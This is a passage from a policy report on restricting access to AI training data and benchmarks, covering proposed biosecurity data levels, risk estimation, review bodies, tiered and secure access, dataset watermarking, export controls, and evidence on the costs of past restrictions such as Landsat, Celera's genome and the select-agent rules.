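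The authors call their levels a "set of hypotheses for further empirical validation". The main hypothesis is that a model learns abilities closely related to what its training data records. The experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 support this for sequences, but not yet for the measurements in the upper levels. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would greatly limit dangerous abilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

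The abstract in *Science* shows that more than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier, more general call for data controls, which followed a conference at Asilomar in California. Four of the *Science* paper's twelve authors signed that call. Axios mistakenly reported that the researchers had endorsed the five-level framework, which has much narrower backing.

### How a ruling would work

The scheme applies only to new data. According to Axios, hazardous data can't be withdrawn once it is on the open web, so a rule for existing files would burden law-abiding archives while everyone else kept their copies. The scheme's effect is limited at first because anyone can still retrain an open model on the old files. It would matter more over time if most of the useful measurements have yet to be made, which is likely because so few exist.

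A scientist would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the expert board. A university or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed these steps to address complaints about the NIH committees that control access to human genomes. The committees can take months, some applicants find their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The group also wants the reviewers to be independent of the agency that funds the research, and the rules to cover private companies. That would take an act of Congress, though the group suggests the NIH could start with its own grantees.

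The authors criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since non-experts can't apply such a vague standard consistently. But they use the same phrase to define their own restricted levels, each of which covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn something. They expect the board's technical rules to fix this, but until the board writes them, two honest committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

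### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner, a University of Virginia academic who views the scheme favorably, considers how it would have applied in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks much of this work might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

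Bloomfield and colleagues had already proposed that governments lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then does a lot of good. Turner quotes this exception but doubts that it would work in time. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so a panel that perhaps hadn't met yet would have had to decide whether the outbreak was significant. Bloomfield and colleagues' published answer doesn't go beyond the exception.

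The delay might have been smaller than Turner fears. A genome without measurements falls under BDL-1, so vaccine designers would have needed only an account to get it. Moderna and BioNTech would presumably have qualified for access to the rest of the data. Pannu says designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, while trials, approval and distribution took far longer. Still, an approval system would have held up the thousands of scientists who switched to coronaviruses that winter, having never worked on them before.

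The exception for the pathogen causing the current outbreak would also leave data about its relatives restricted. According to Pannu, COVID-19 vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the original SARS virus, which caused an outbreak in 2003. Under this exception, a newcomer in January 2020 might have got the latest measurements freely but had to apply for the older ones that explained them.

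Governments could approve laboratories before an outbreak. A university could keep a list of staff who have passed the checks, and those staff could open any related data within hours of an alert without anyone publishing it. This would be safer than making the exception automatic, so that restrictions lift whenever health officials report a cluster of cases from an unknown virus and stay lifted until a panel restores them. Such clusters are common and few become pandemics, so each false alarm would make more data permanently public.

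### A test for any dataset

The data levels are no help with radar images or a simulated office. A test that works for those too can build on RAND's questions about maps, which were whether the information is useful to an attacker, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether restricting it would cost more than it saves. For training data and benchmarks, a reviewer needs answers to five questions:

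- How specific is the material to a harmful use?
- How easily could someone replace it?
- Who would gain access, and what else do they need?
- Can the owner undo the release?
- What would defenders and ordinary users gain?

Most of the answers fit into a single estimate:

*expected added harm = actors who gain access × rise in each one's chance of success × harm from each success*

The reviewer first considers which people, groups or states would attempt harm and would get the material because of the release. The reviewer then estimates the uplift, which is how much the material would raise these actors' chance of success compared with the best substitute. Uplift depends on how specific the material is and how easily the actors could replace it. Finally, the reviewer compares the added harm with the benefit of the release.

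Suppose a laboratory has measured how changes to a virus affect its spread. The numbers in this example are invented. If the laboratory publishes the data, 20 people who want to cause an outbreak will eventually obtain the data. Each would have a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the best substitute, and the data raises this to 1.5 percent. Each successful attack kills 2,000 people. Publication also helps researchers develop treatments that save 150 lives. If the laboratory shares the data only with vetted users, one attacker still obtains it, and researchers achieve 80 percent of the benefit.

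| | Publish | Share with vetted users | Share with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get the data | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in each one's chance of success | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | None |
| Expected added deaths | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Lives saved | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Net lives saved | -50 | 110 | 0 |

Vetted access is clearly best here. But if the data raises each attacker's chance from 1 percent to only 1.05 percent, the expected added deaths fall to 20 with publication and one with vetting. Publication then saves a net 130 lives and vetting 119. The two options save the same net number of lives when the rise is about 0.08 percentage points. A trial would need roughly 250,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise that small.

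The estimate can't settle a close case, because nobody will ever know the most important number precisely enough, but it can show how much harm each mistake would do. In this example, wrongly choosing vetting loses 11 lives, while wrongly publishing loses 160. The laboratory can also publish later if the danger proves small, but it can't take back a published file. Both facts favour starting with restrictions. They would matter less if vetting were so slow that researchers lost half the benefit, so the deadlines and appeals are important.

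The formula simplifies a lot. A reviewer should estimate the expected harm from amateurs, skilled groups and states separately and add up the results, since the same dataset may be useless to an amateur and redundant for a state. An easier method may also tempt more people to try. An average can also obscure a small chance of a very large loss. For example, 200 expected deaths could mean a one in 10,000 chance of two million deaths, which many people would take more trouble to avoid than 200 certain deaths.

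The increase in risk also depends on what else the user has. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a greater one if the user can also get DNA made or is an insider. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, warns that individually harmless records may reveal a pathogen's dangerous traits when combined. The reviewer therefore has to ask what the new dataset adds to those already public, and the answer can change after release.

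### Four decisions

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish labelled radar images of vehicles. If they show T-72 tanks and other vehicles that have been in public radar collections for decades, publishing them adds almost no harm, because an army can already download real images or simulate good ones, and a terrorist has no radar to use them with. Images of civilian vehicles can help a military model learn from fewer examples, but the laboratory can publish those too, because anyone can hire a van and take images of it.

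The answer is different for radar images that an air force has secretly recorded of a new missile launcher. Only a few armies could use them, but those armies may have no other way to get the same views. An army whose radar resembles the air force's would gain the most, so the reviewer should find out which armies have a similar one. Publication would add little for defenders, because the air force can share the images with allies directly. An export licence fits this case, as does a platform like Ukraine's, where allies train models without taking copies of the images.

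New measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread could directly help someone make a more transmissible virus. Without them, that person would have to repeat difficult experiments. Few people could make such a virus, but the harm could be enormous. The measurements also help scientists design vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Those scientists mostly work at a small number of known institutions, so vetting them should cost less than vetting the millions of people who use maps or street photographs. The measurements should be restricted at first. The restriction should end if later tests show that models can infer the same information from public genomes, because it would then achieve nothing.

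A reviewer can partly assess the risk of publishing a quiz on hazardous knowledge in an afternoon by giving the questions to the best publicly available models, including open models trained not to refuse. If these models get most of the answers right, the answer key adds little for an attacker. If they fail on practical questions about dangerous organisms, the maker should keep the key private and let an independent tester run the quiz on other people's models. Most people need only the scores, so they lose little. The maker can still publish a proxy such as WMDP for researchers. The reviewer should separately assess any benchmark with an automatic grader, because a developer can train a model on it even if its answers teach a human reader nothing.

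A publication reviewer can approve the simulated office straight away, but an export official worried about China's progress has to define the formula's terms differently. The actors are a handful of Chinese laboratories, the rise is how much the American tasks would improve their models compared with tasks they could build or copy themselves, and the harm is whatever the United States loses when its lead shrinks. There is no agreed unit for that loss, but the improvement is easier to measure than anything about a virus, because a developer can train one copy of a model on the American tasks and another on the best substitute, then compare the results. A government that wants to restrict such sales could ask for this comparison first.

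### Who reviews data now

Conferences already review many datasets, though mostly for reasons other than dual-use risk. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. Its reviewers can usually examine the data itself, and they can refer a worrying submission to ethics reviewers, who advise the people who accept papers. The conference also asks authors to describe their safeguards if their data or model has a high risk of misuse. But many authors have already put their dataset online when they submit it, so a rejection prevents publication at the conference but leaves the data available. Ethics reviewers are also more used to judging privacy, consent and bias than dual-use risk, and they can't train a large model in a few weeks to find out what the data adds.

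Journals have similar limits. The National Academies' workshop record, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), describes a committee that the American Society for Microbiology set up after the bird flu dispute. Editors flag worrying papers, and a varied group of experts discusses them. By the time of the workshop, the society had asked for changes to some papers but had never rejected one over safety or security. Michael Imperiale, an original member of the government's biosecurity board who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told the workshop that publication is "way too late in the process" to stop anything. He also worried that authors facing a strict journal would try others until one accepted the paper.

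Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, can stop a release slightly earlier. bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material and look harder at riskier ones. Staff at Dryad, an archive for research data from all fields, check every submission, especially for sensitive or private data, and send authors elsewhere if their data needs tighter control. Dangerous data about a virus can be harder to recognise than a patient's name, because it looks much like any other table of numbers. Richard Sever, whose organisation ran both preprint servers, told the workshop that screeners need a way of "knowing what is something we should worry about".

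Funders can act before the data exists and can make restrictions a condition of funding, but they know less about a project than the people doing it. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds research and builds biological models, said the organization had struggled to find guidance and was developing its own risk framework with outside experts. Researchers understand their data best but often overlook its dangers. Imperiale, a virologist, said he had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the biosecurity board.

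Laboratories that review their own releases are best placed to judge them, because they can examine the data before anyone else has it. A large AI company can also train models with and without a dataset and compare them. Even these reviewers find the decisions hard. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does biodefence research for the American government, said his laboratory was extending its reviews of dangerous experiments to computational work but lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently. AI companies' release reviews concentrate on finished models. A company that keeps its training data private has no release to review, and one that sells data has a financial interest in approving the sale.

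Outsiders may never hear about the most valuable collections. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, by the National Academies, notes that American companies need not deposit privately funded biological data in national archives and are themselves responsible for securing it. No existing body assesses what a new dataset would make possible when combined with everything already public, although a central board could at least try.

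### Between open and closed

A reviewer who finds a dataset too risky to publish has several choices, including delaying its release. A delay is useful if the laboratory spends the time training models with and without the data, or telling the people who can fix a problem. Otherwise it achieves little, as with satellite images used for training. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes a related case for models, and recommends that evaluators use the period before a release to consider what a model might gain from extra biological data. Several people at the National Academies workshop also suggested starting with narrow access and widening it as reviewers learn more, which reverses the usual order.

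Partial release suits data in which only a few details are dangerous. A laboratory can publish its conclusions and methods of analysis but withhold individual measurements, or publish averages instead of full records. Carter and Butchello describe a recent case in which Microsoft researchers tested whether AI-redesigned genetic sequences could get past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. *Science* published the study, while IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, worked with Microsoft to offer the riskier data and software under tiered access.

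Sharing only with vetted users requires deciding whom to trust. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts to work out reasonable checks for their framework, which they wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. The framework is designed for biological AI models, which it sorts into four risk levels. Its most useful idea is that the checks should depend on the kind of access a user gets. Someone who downloads a whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, but the developer keeps control of the model if users can only send it queries.

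| Risk level of the model | Who may download it | Who may send it queries |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At the low level of checks, a user might need only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution to count as identifiable and legitimate. At the medium level, the developer could also make a video call and look for publications or conference talks. At the high level, it could ask for grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the project. Carter and Butchello warn that such checks favour people at rich, established institutions and can shut out legitimate researchers in poorer countries. One of their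 interviewees thought a person, rather than an automated check, should evaluate the information users provide.

NTI suggests that a developer could publish its code and data but keep the trained model private, if training takes more computing power than most people can afford. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the data levels, in which Bloomfield and colleagues assume that computing power is widely accessible and data is scarce. Their assumption seems safer for virus measurements, because a user can retrain an existing open model on a small dataset for much less than the cost of training a new one. NTI's suggestion may hold for a very large collection, but only until computing becomes cheaper.

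Vetting has another weakness. Brase told the workshop that once anyone has a copy, "it's out of your control". Secure computing rooms, or trusted research environments, avoid this by never giving out copies. Researchers send their programs to the data, staff or software check the results, and only approved results leave. Pannu reports that OpenSAFELY, a British system set up in 2020, lets researchers study health records covering about 95 percent of the population this way. The NIH's All of Us programme, with over 750,000 participants, offers summary data to anyone who accepts its terms online. Judd explains that researchers need a link to an approved institution, ethics training and a signed agreement to use individual records, which nobody can download.

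These systems mostly run statistics, which need far less computing power than training a large model. A secure room for AI would need many expensive chips and would have to keep the trained model inside, or at least restrict who gets it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Pannu would rather have universities and research groups run the rooms to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones. She also thinks such rooms could attract researchers, since AI developers prefer one well-organised collection to dozens of scattered files.

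Query-only access gives users the least access to the data. A benchmark's owner can run a model on hidden questions and return a score, and a laboratory can train a model on restricted measurements and answer questions about particular variants. This may reach more people than publication would, as Carter and Butchello argue, because users don't need their own chips or much technical skill. The owner can, and must, watch for unusual patterns of queries, because someone could otherwise distil its model. Limiting the number of queries slows distillation, but it also restricts honest researchers who want to compare thousands of variants.

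All the intermediate options need staff to check applications and keep systems running for years. Turner, who sits on promotion committees, notes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities took years to give scientists credit for open software, and doubts they would value a managed release as highly. A young researcher who puts a dataset behind an application form would have more work and probably fewer citations. Funders could change this by paying for hosting and counting restricted datasets as publications when they award grants.

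## What would controls on data cost, and could they be enforced?

Vetting users and licensing sales only improve safety if somebody can catch the people who break the rules. Both also slow down or turn away people who are mostly honest. Researchers have measured parts of each problem, although much of the evidence on how controls affect honest people comes from restrictions unrelated to AI.

### Data, weights and chips

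Training data and model weights are easier to smuggle than advanced chips. The later training material that did much to make the Olmo 3 models useful takes up 180 gigabytes, and the weights of the 32-billion-weight version take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Both fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Someone smuggling a thousand advanced chips has to divert the physical chips, move them across a border and find enough electricity to run them.

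| | Training data | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A factory has to make another chip |
| Suppliers | Anyone for web text, a few companies for most specialised data | A few laboratories for the strongest models | Few, and they depend on equipment made mostly in three countries |
| Ways to trace it | Access logs and hidden marks | Access logs and the model's behaviour | Shipping records and inspections |
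| After one leak | Anyone can copy that edition | Anyone with enough chips can run that model | The thief has the stolen chips and no more |

Data is in some ways harder to guard than model weights. Someone who steals a tenth of a set of worked examples can train on them, but a tenth of a model's weights isn't enough to run the model. A laboratory can also sell the use of a model for years while keeping the weights on its own servers. A data company normally has to give each buyer the files, which can then leak from the buyer too.

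Customs officers never see most of these data transfers. SIPRI notes that officials must rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### What the available tools can prove

A customer check identifies who is asking for the data if the person tells the truth. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from an American supplier in 1995. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed a false letterhead that gave his home address as a laboratory. He received three vials. Staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to complain that they were late, and police later found the vials unopened in his car. If he had ordered a data file instead, police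 could not have been sure they had recovered every copy.

Access logs record which account opened or copied a file and when, but not what the recipient did next. An auditor can compare a seller's logs with its invoices and emails, which makes false records harder to maintain. But the auditor has no right to inspect a foreign customer's computers unless the contract grants it.

Another approach is to test a finished model for traces of the data, most obviously by checking whether it predicts the restricted text unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why this isn't proof. An accuser would need to know how the same model would have behaved without the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out. Comparing the text with newer documents doesn't solve the problem, since those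 may be harder to predict simply because they mention later events.

An owner who plans ahead can better detect whether a model was trained on its data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article, which gives a billion possibilities. A model that never learned from the article or a copy of it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking the real number among the 1,000 most likely, however the company trained it.

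Other marks use invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes strings of these characters in two halves, a cue and a reply. If an auditor gives a model the cue and it produces the reply, the model was probably trained on the marked text. A cautious buyer could delete the characters with a simple cleaning program.

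Watermarks spread the signal through ordinary wording. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword invented documents to slightly favour words chosen by a secret key, then trained small models on the reworded text. When marked text made up about 6 percent of the training text, a test for the watermark perfectly distinguished models trained on it from models that were not, though with only four trials at that level. At about 0.05 percent, the test did little better than guessing. The tester also needs to see the probability the model assigns to each next word, which many companies don't reveal.

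Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) avoid that requirement in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*. They edited benchmark questions so that 250 secretly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often than usual. After training a model on the questions, they asked it to write 20,000 new ones and counted the pairs. The test detected the training in 58 of 60 runs, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. When the marked questions made up 0.7 percent of the training text, the test still worked on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones.

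These results are more encouraging for purpose-built data than for web text, because developers usually add purpose-built data late in training, when it makes up a larger share of the data. But all these studies tested models that learn to reproduce text. In a training environment, a model learns from its own graded attempts, so a mark in the seller's wording might not carry over to the model. Measurements are also awkward to mark, because a seller can reword a legal answer without changing its meaning but can't change a number in a table of virus experiments without making the table wrong.

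A positive test shows that a model learned from marked material, but not who supplied it. A seller could put a different mark in each customer's copy, which would help identify the source of a leak. Even then, a laboratory's model might carry a faint mark only because it was distilled from another company's model that had trained on the data. The tests also require access to the suspect model. Such access is realistic when a Chinese company sells a chatbot to the public, but no army will let a foreign inspector query the detector in its missiles.

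### Known buyers, anonymous buyers and synthetic data

When an American company builds a simulated office to train a foreign laboratory's AI model, the deal leaves a record of contracts, payments and months of correspondence. A handful of companies make most of these training environments, so inspectors can start with them. A foreign laboratory could buy through a front company, but an environment has to suit the model being trained, so the front company would need to answer detailed questions about what the laboratory's model can do. A seller that didn't ask those questions would have a poor excuse for not knowing who the real customer was.

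A public download leaves little of this evidence. The website may record an internet address, but the user can disguise it, and anyone who has the file can post it elsewhere. To enforce a rule on downloads, officials would have to watch thousands of websites and millions of users, and a single copy could still defeat the rule. Restricting the original release is far more practical than policing downloads.

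Synthetic data, which is generated by a model, weakens both kinds of control. If a laboratory isn't allowed to buy certain answers, it can distil them from another model. If it obtains a restricted dataset anyway, it can have a model rewrite every example before training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary rewriting can erase any watermark. Marks based on unusual subject matter may last longer than marks based on wording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that even after the marked text was fully paraphrased, its test correctly identified which of two models had been trained on it at least 86 percent of the time. However, the study took its assumptions about how well each mark works from earlier research.

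A buyer could also use a few purchased environments as patterns for hundreds of new ones that share no files with the originals. An inspector who found the new ones would struggle to show where the ideas came from. But rewriting existing data can't produce new observations, so synthetic data does much less to undermine a control on new virus measurements or on radar images of a secret launcher.

### CSET's judgement after six years

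In February 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed which parts of AI the United States could usefully control. It concluded that new export controls on datasets without military use "are unlikely to succeed and should not be implemented". Such controls might also weaken American companies and damage the government's relations with leading AI firms and researchers. CSET considered militarily sensitive datasets useful targets, but said that existing law already covered them and that enforcement would still be difficult.

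It preferred to control the equipment for making AI chips, because few companies have the expertise to produce it and most of them are in allied countries. Cremean, citing the same assessment, reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together made about 94 percent of this equipment.

In 2020, developers relied mostly on text and images that anyone could collect, so a control on data would have restricted American companies without keeping much from their rivals. Laboratories now also pay specialists for tasks and environments that aren't on the internet, and a few American sellers dominate that trade. The government could probably enforce a ban on most large, direct sales by those sellers. The leading laboratories might welcome a ban, since it would stop their suppliers from helping competitors.

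However, the expertise behind this data is much less rare than the expertise behind chip-making machines. Good lawyers, accountants and programmers live in every large country, and companies in Australia, India and China already compete for the business. Even for chip-making equipment, controls by the United States alone were not enough. After it acted in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies sold record quantities of equipment to China, according to Cremean, until their governments adopted similar controls. The United States could close that gap by persuading two allies, but for specialised data it would need many more countries, and the most important alternative suppliers may be in China itself.

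CSET's judgement therefore still looks right for public and general-purpose datasets. For purpose-built data, a ban on sales would be easier to enforce now than in 2020, but it is still difficult to keep a rival from gaining the abilities that such data provides, partly because of distillation and synthetic data.

### What earlier restrictions cost

Landsat, the American government's series of Earth-observing satellites, is an example of data becoming easier to get. The government made the images free online in 2008. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads then rose substantially and that scientific and practical uses expanded rapidly. It is unclear how much of this growth came from the policy, because computers and internet connections were also improving.

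The best measurement of how access to data affects research comes from an earlier change to Landsat, the US satellite imaging programme. A private company ran Landsat from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 an image and forbade customers to share. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 publications up to 2005 that used or cited Landsat. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Some blocks already had many clear images by 1985 and others had few, largely because of clouds and technical faults. If access mattered, research should have grown more after 1995 in the blocks with more images.

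Publications about the well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and highly cited ones rose about sixfold from a very low base. The price cut and the freedom to share came at the same time, so the study can't show which mattered more. It suggests that even a partial relaxation can have a large effect.

The human genome provides evidence about a short restriction on data. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft genome containing 1,682 genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but users couldn't redistribute it and needed a licence to develop a product. The restrictions ended once the public project had sequenced all these genes, which it did by 2003.

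*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) found that Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others' rates, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests.

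That comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after their release, and compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Across her methods, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. Scientists soon published about as much each year on the 2003 genes as on the 2002 genes, but knowledge about the 2003 genes never caught up, so the extra year of restriction seems to have permanently set it back by about a year. Celera may still have done more good than harm, because its competition probably sped up the public project, but Williams doesn't try to settle that.

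American rules on dangerous microbes show what stricter security can cost. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules for "select agents", the microbes and toxins that laboratories may hold only with government approval. A team at Carnegie Mellon University later counted the papers published per million dollars of research funding. Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the results.

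| Subject | Papers per $1 million before the rules | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| A microbe outside the rules, for comparison | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Research on the comparison microbe also became less productive, so the rules can't explain the whole fall. If productivity in anthrax and Ebola research had fallen at the same rate, anthrax researchers would have published about 11 papers per million dollars and Ebola researchers about nine. The gap between those figures and the actual ones doesn't isolate the rules' effect, because the government was also spending heavily on these subjects, and new laboratories take years to produce results.

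Interviews make it more believable that the rules caused some of the loss. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists spent research money on guards, cameras and walls, and had to record precise volumes when moving samples within a laboratory. An Army virologist said that getting access to a high-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but took newcomers six to nine months by 2010.

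Controls on data would avoid some of these costs, such as those of physical barriers and sample counts, but would still involve background checks, paperwork and delays. Berger (2018) distinguishes the direct cost of compliance from opportunity costs such as abandoned projects, lost training and institutions that give up the work. Counting papers can reveal some of these losses, but not which project would have produced a vaccine.

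### Who would pay

Companies that sell restricted products lose customers. According to Cremean, American chip companies lost about $130 billion in market value after the controls of October 2022. China bought nearly a third of the world's chips, whereas the data seller Mercor says Chinese customers provide less than 1 percent of its revenue. A ban on data sales to China would probably cost established American sellers much less, at least until they wanted to expand in Asia.

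Researchers with little money or few connections tend to lose more from restrictions on scientific data. After access to Landsat satellite images improved, most of the growth in publications came from lower-ranked universities and from countries outside the high-income group. Newcomers also studied 3,982 places that no Landsat paper had examined before, compared with 1,965 for scientists who had used the images when they were expensive. One newcomer used the images to study how a freshwater snail spreads disease in Sichuan. Restricting data would therefore exclude some scientists and leave some questions unstudied.

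Many compliance costs are fixed, so they burden small laboratories more than large ones. Celera charged universities between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory with access to its database. A large research group could absorb that fee, or the salary of someone to handle applications and security, more easily than a small one.

Foreign students and collaborators face restrictions unrelated to their own conduct. The select-agent rules bar most nationals of US-designated state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. American anthrax and Ebola researchers also worked less with foreign laboratories after 2002. Despite fears to the contrary, scientists didn't leave the field in large numbers and collaboration within the United States continued, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010).

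Controls could keep hazardous datasets and benchmarks from outside researchers who check companies' safety claims, while the companies would still have them. These researchers need the data to find faults that a company has missed or would rather not mention, but many work alone or in small non-profits that can't easily pass an institutional check. Marked benchmarks could help a little, because a tester can use the marks to find out whether a company trained its model on the questions.

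### Do narrow controls stay narrow?

Supporters of narrow controls can accept all this evidence. Nobody proposes to restrict Landsat images or ordinary human genes to stop a weapon. If Pannu's guess is right, the top two biosecurity data levels would affect very few laboratories and most users of biological data would notice nothing. Losing even 30 percent of the research on a few datasets might be justified if it prevented a pandemic. Narrow rules are also easier to enforce, because officials can get to know the laboratories involved.

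Opponents doubt that the rules would stay so narrow. An official who leaves a dangerous item off a list may be blamed for an attack, but nobody is blamed for research that never happened. The select-agent list grew from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 by 2008 (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025, *Trimming tiers*). At first, only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register, but after 2001 any laboratory that possessed one did. By the end of 2012 the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

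The list has also shrunk. After President Obama ordered a review in 2010, officials cut the list to 66 entries and created a stricter top tier for the 13 most dangerous. Since then they have added two microbes to the top tier and removed none. Wells and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of a published standard for taking an agent off the list or out of the top tier. They also point out that the government has no way to tell whether the rules reduce risk, so a scientist who wants an agent removed can describe the burden of the rules but has no measure of their benefit to compare it with.

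Other controls have loosened over time. The United States relaxed its encryption rules after foreign products and court cases made them hard to defend, and its special conditions on new satellites expire unless officials renew them. The select-agent list, which widened, had no expiry date and faced no pressure from commercial rivals. Restricted pathogen data would have few commercial users to lobby for its release, so a rule with no end date would be more likely to widen like the select-agent list than to loosen like the encryption rules.
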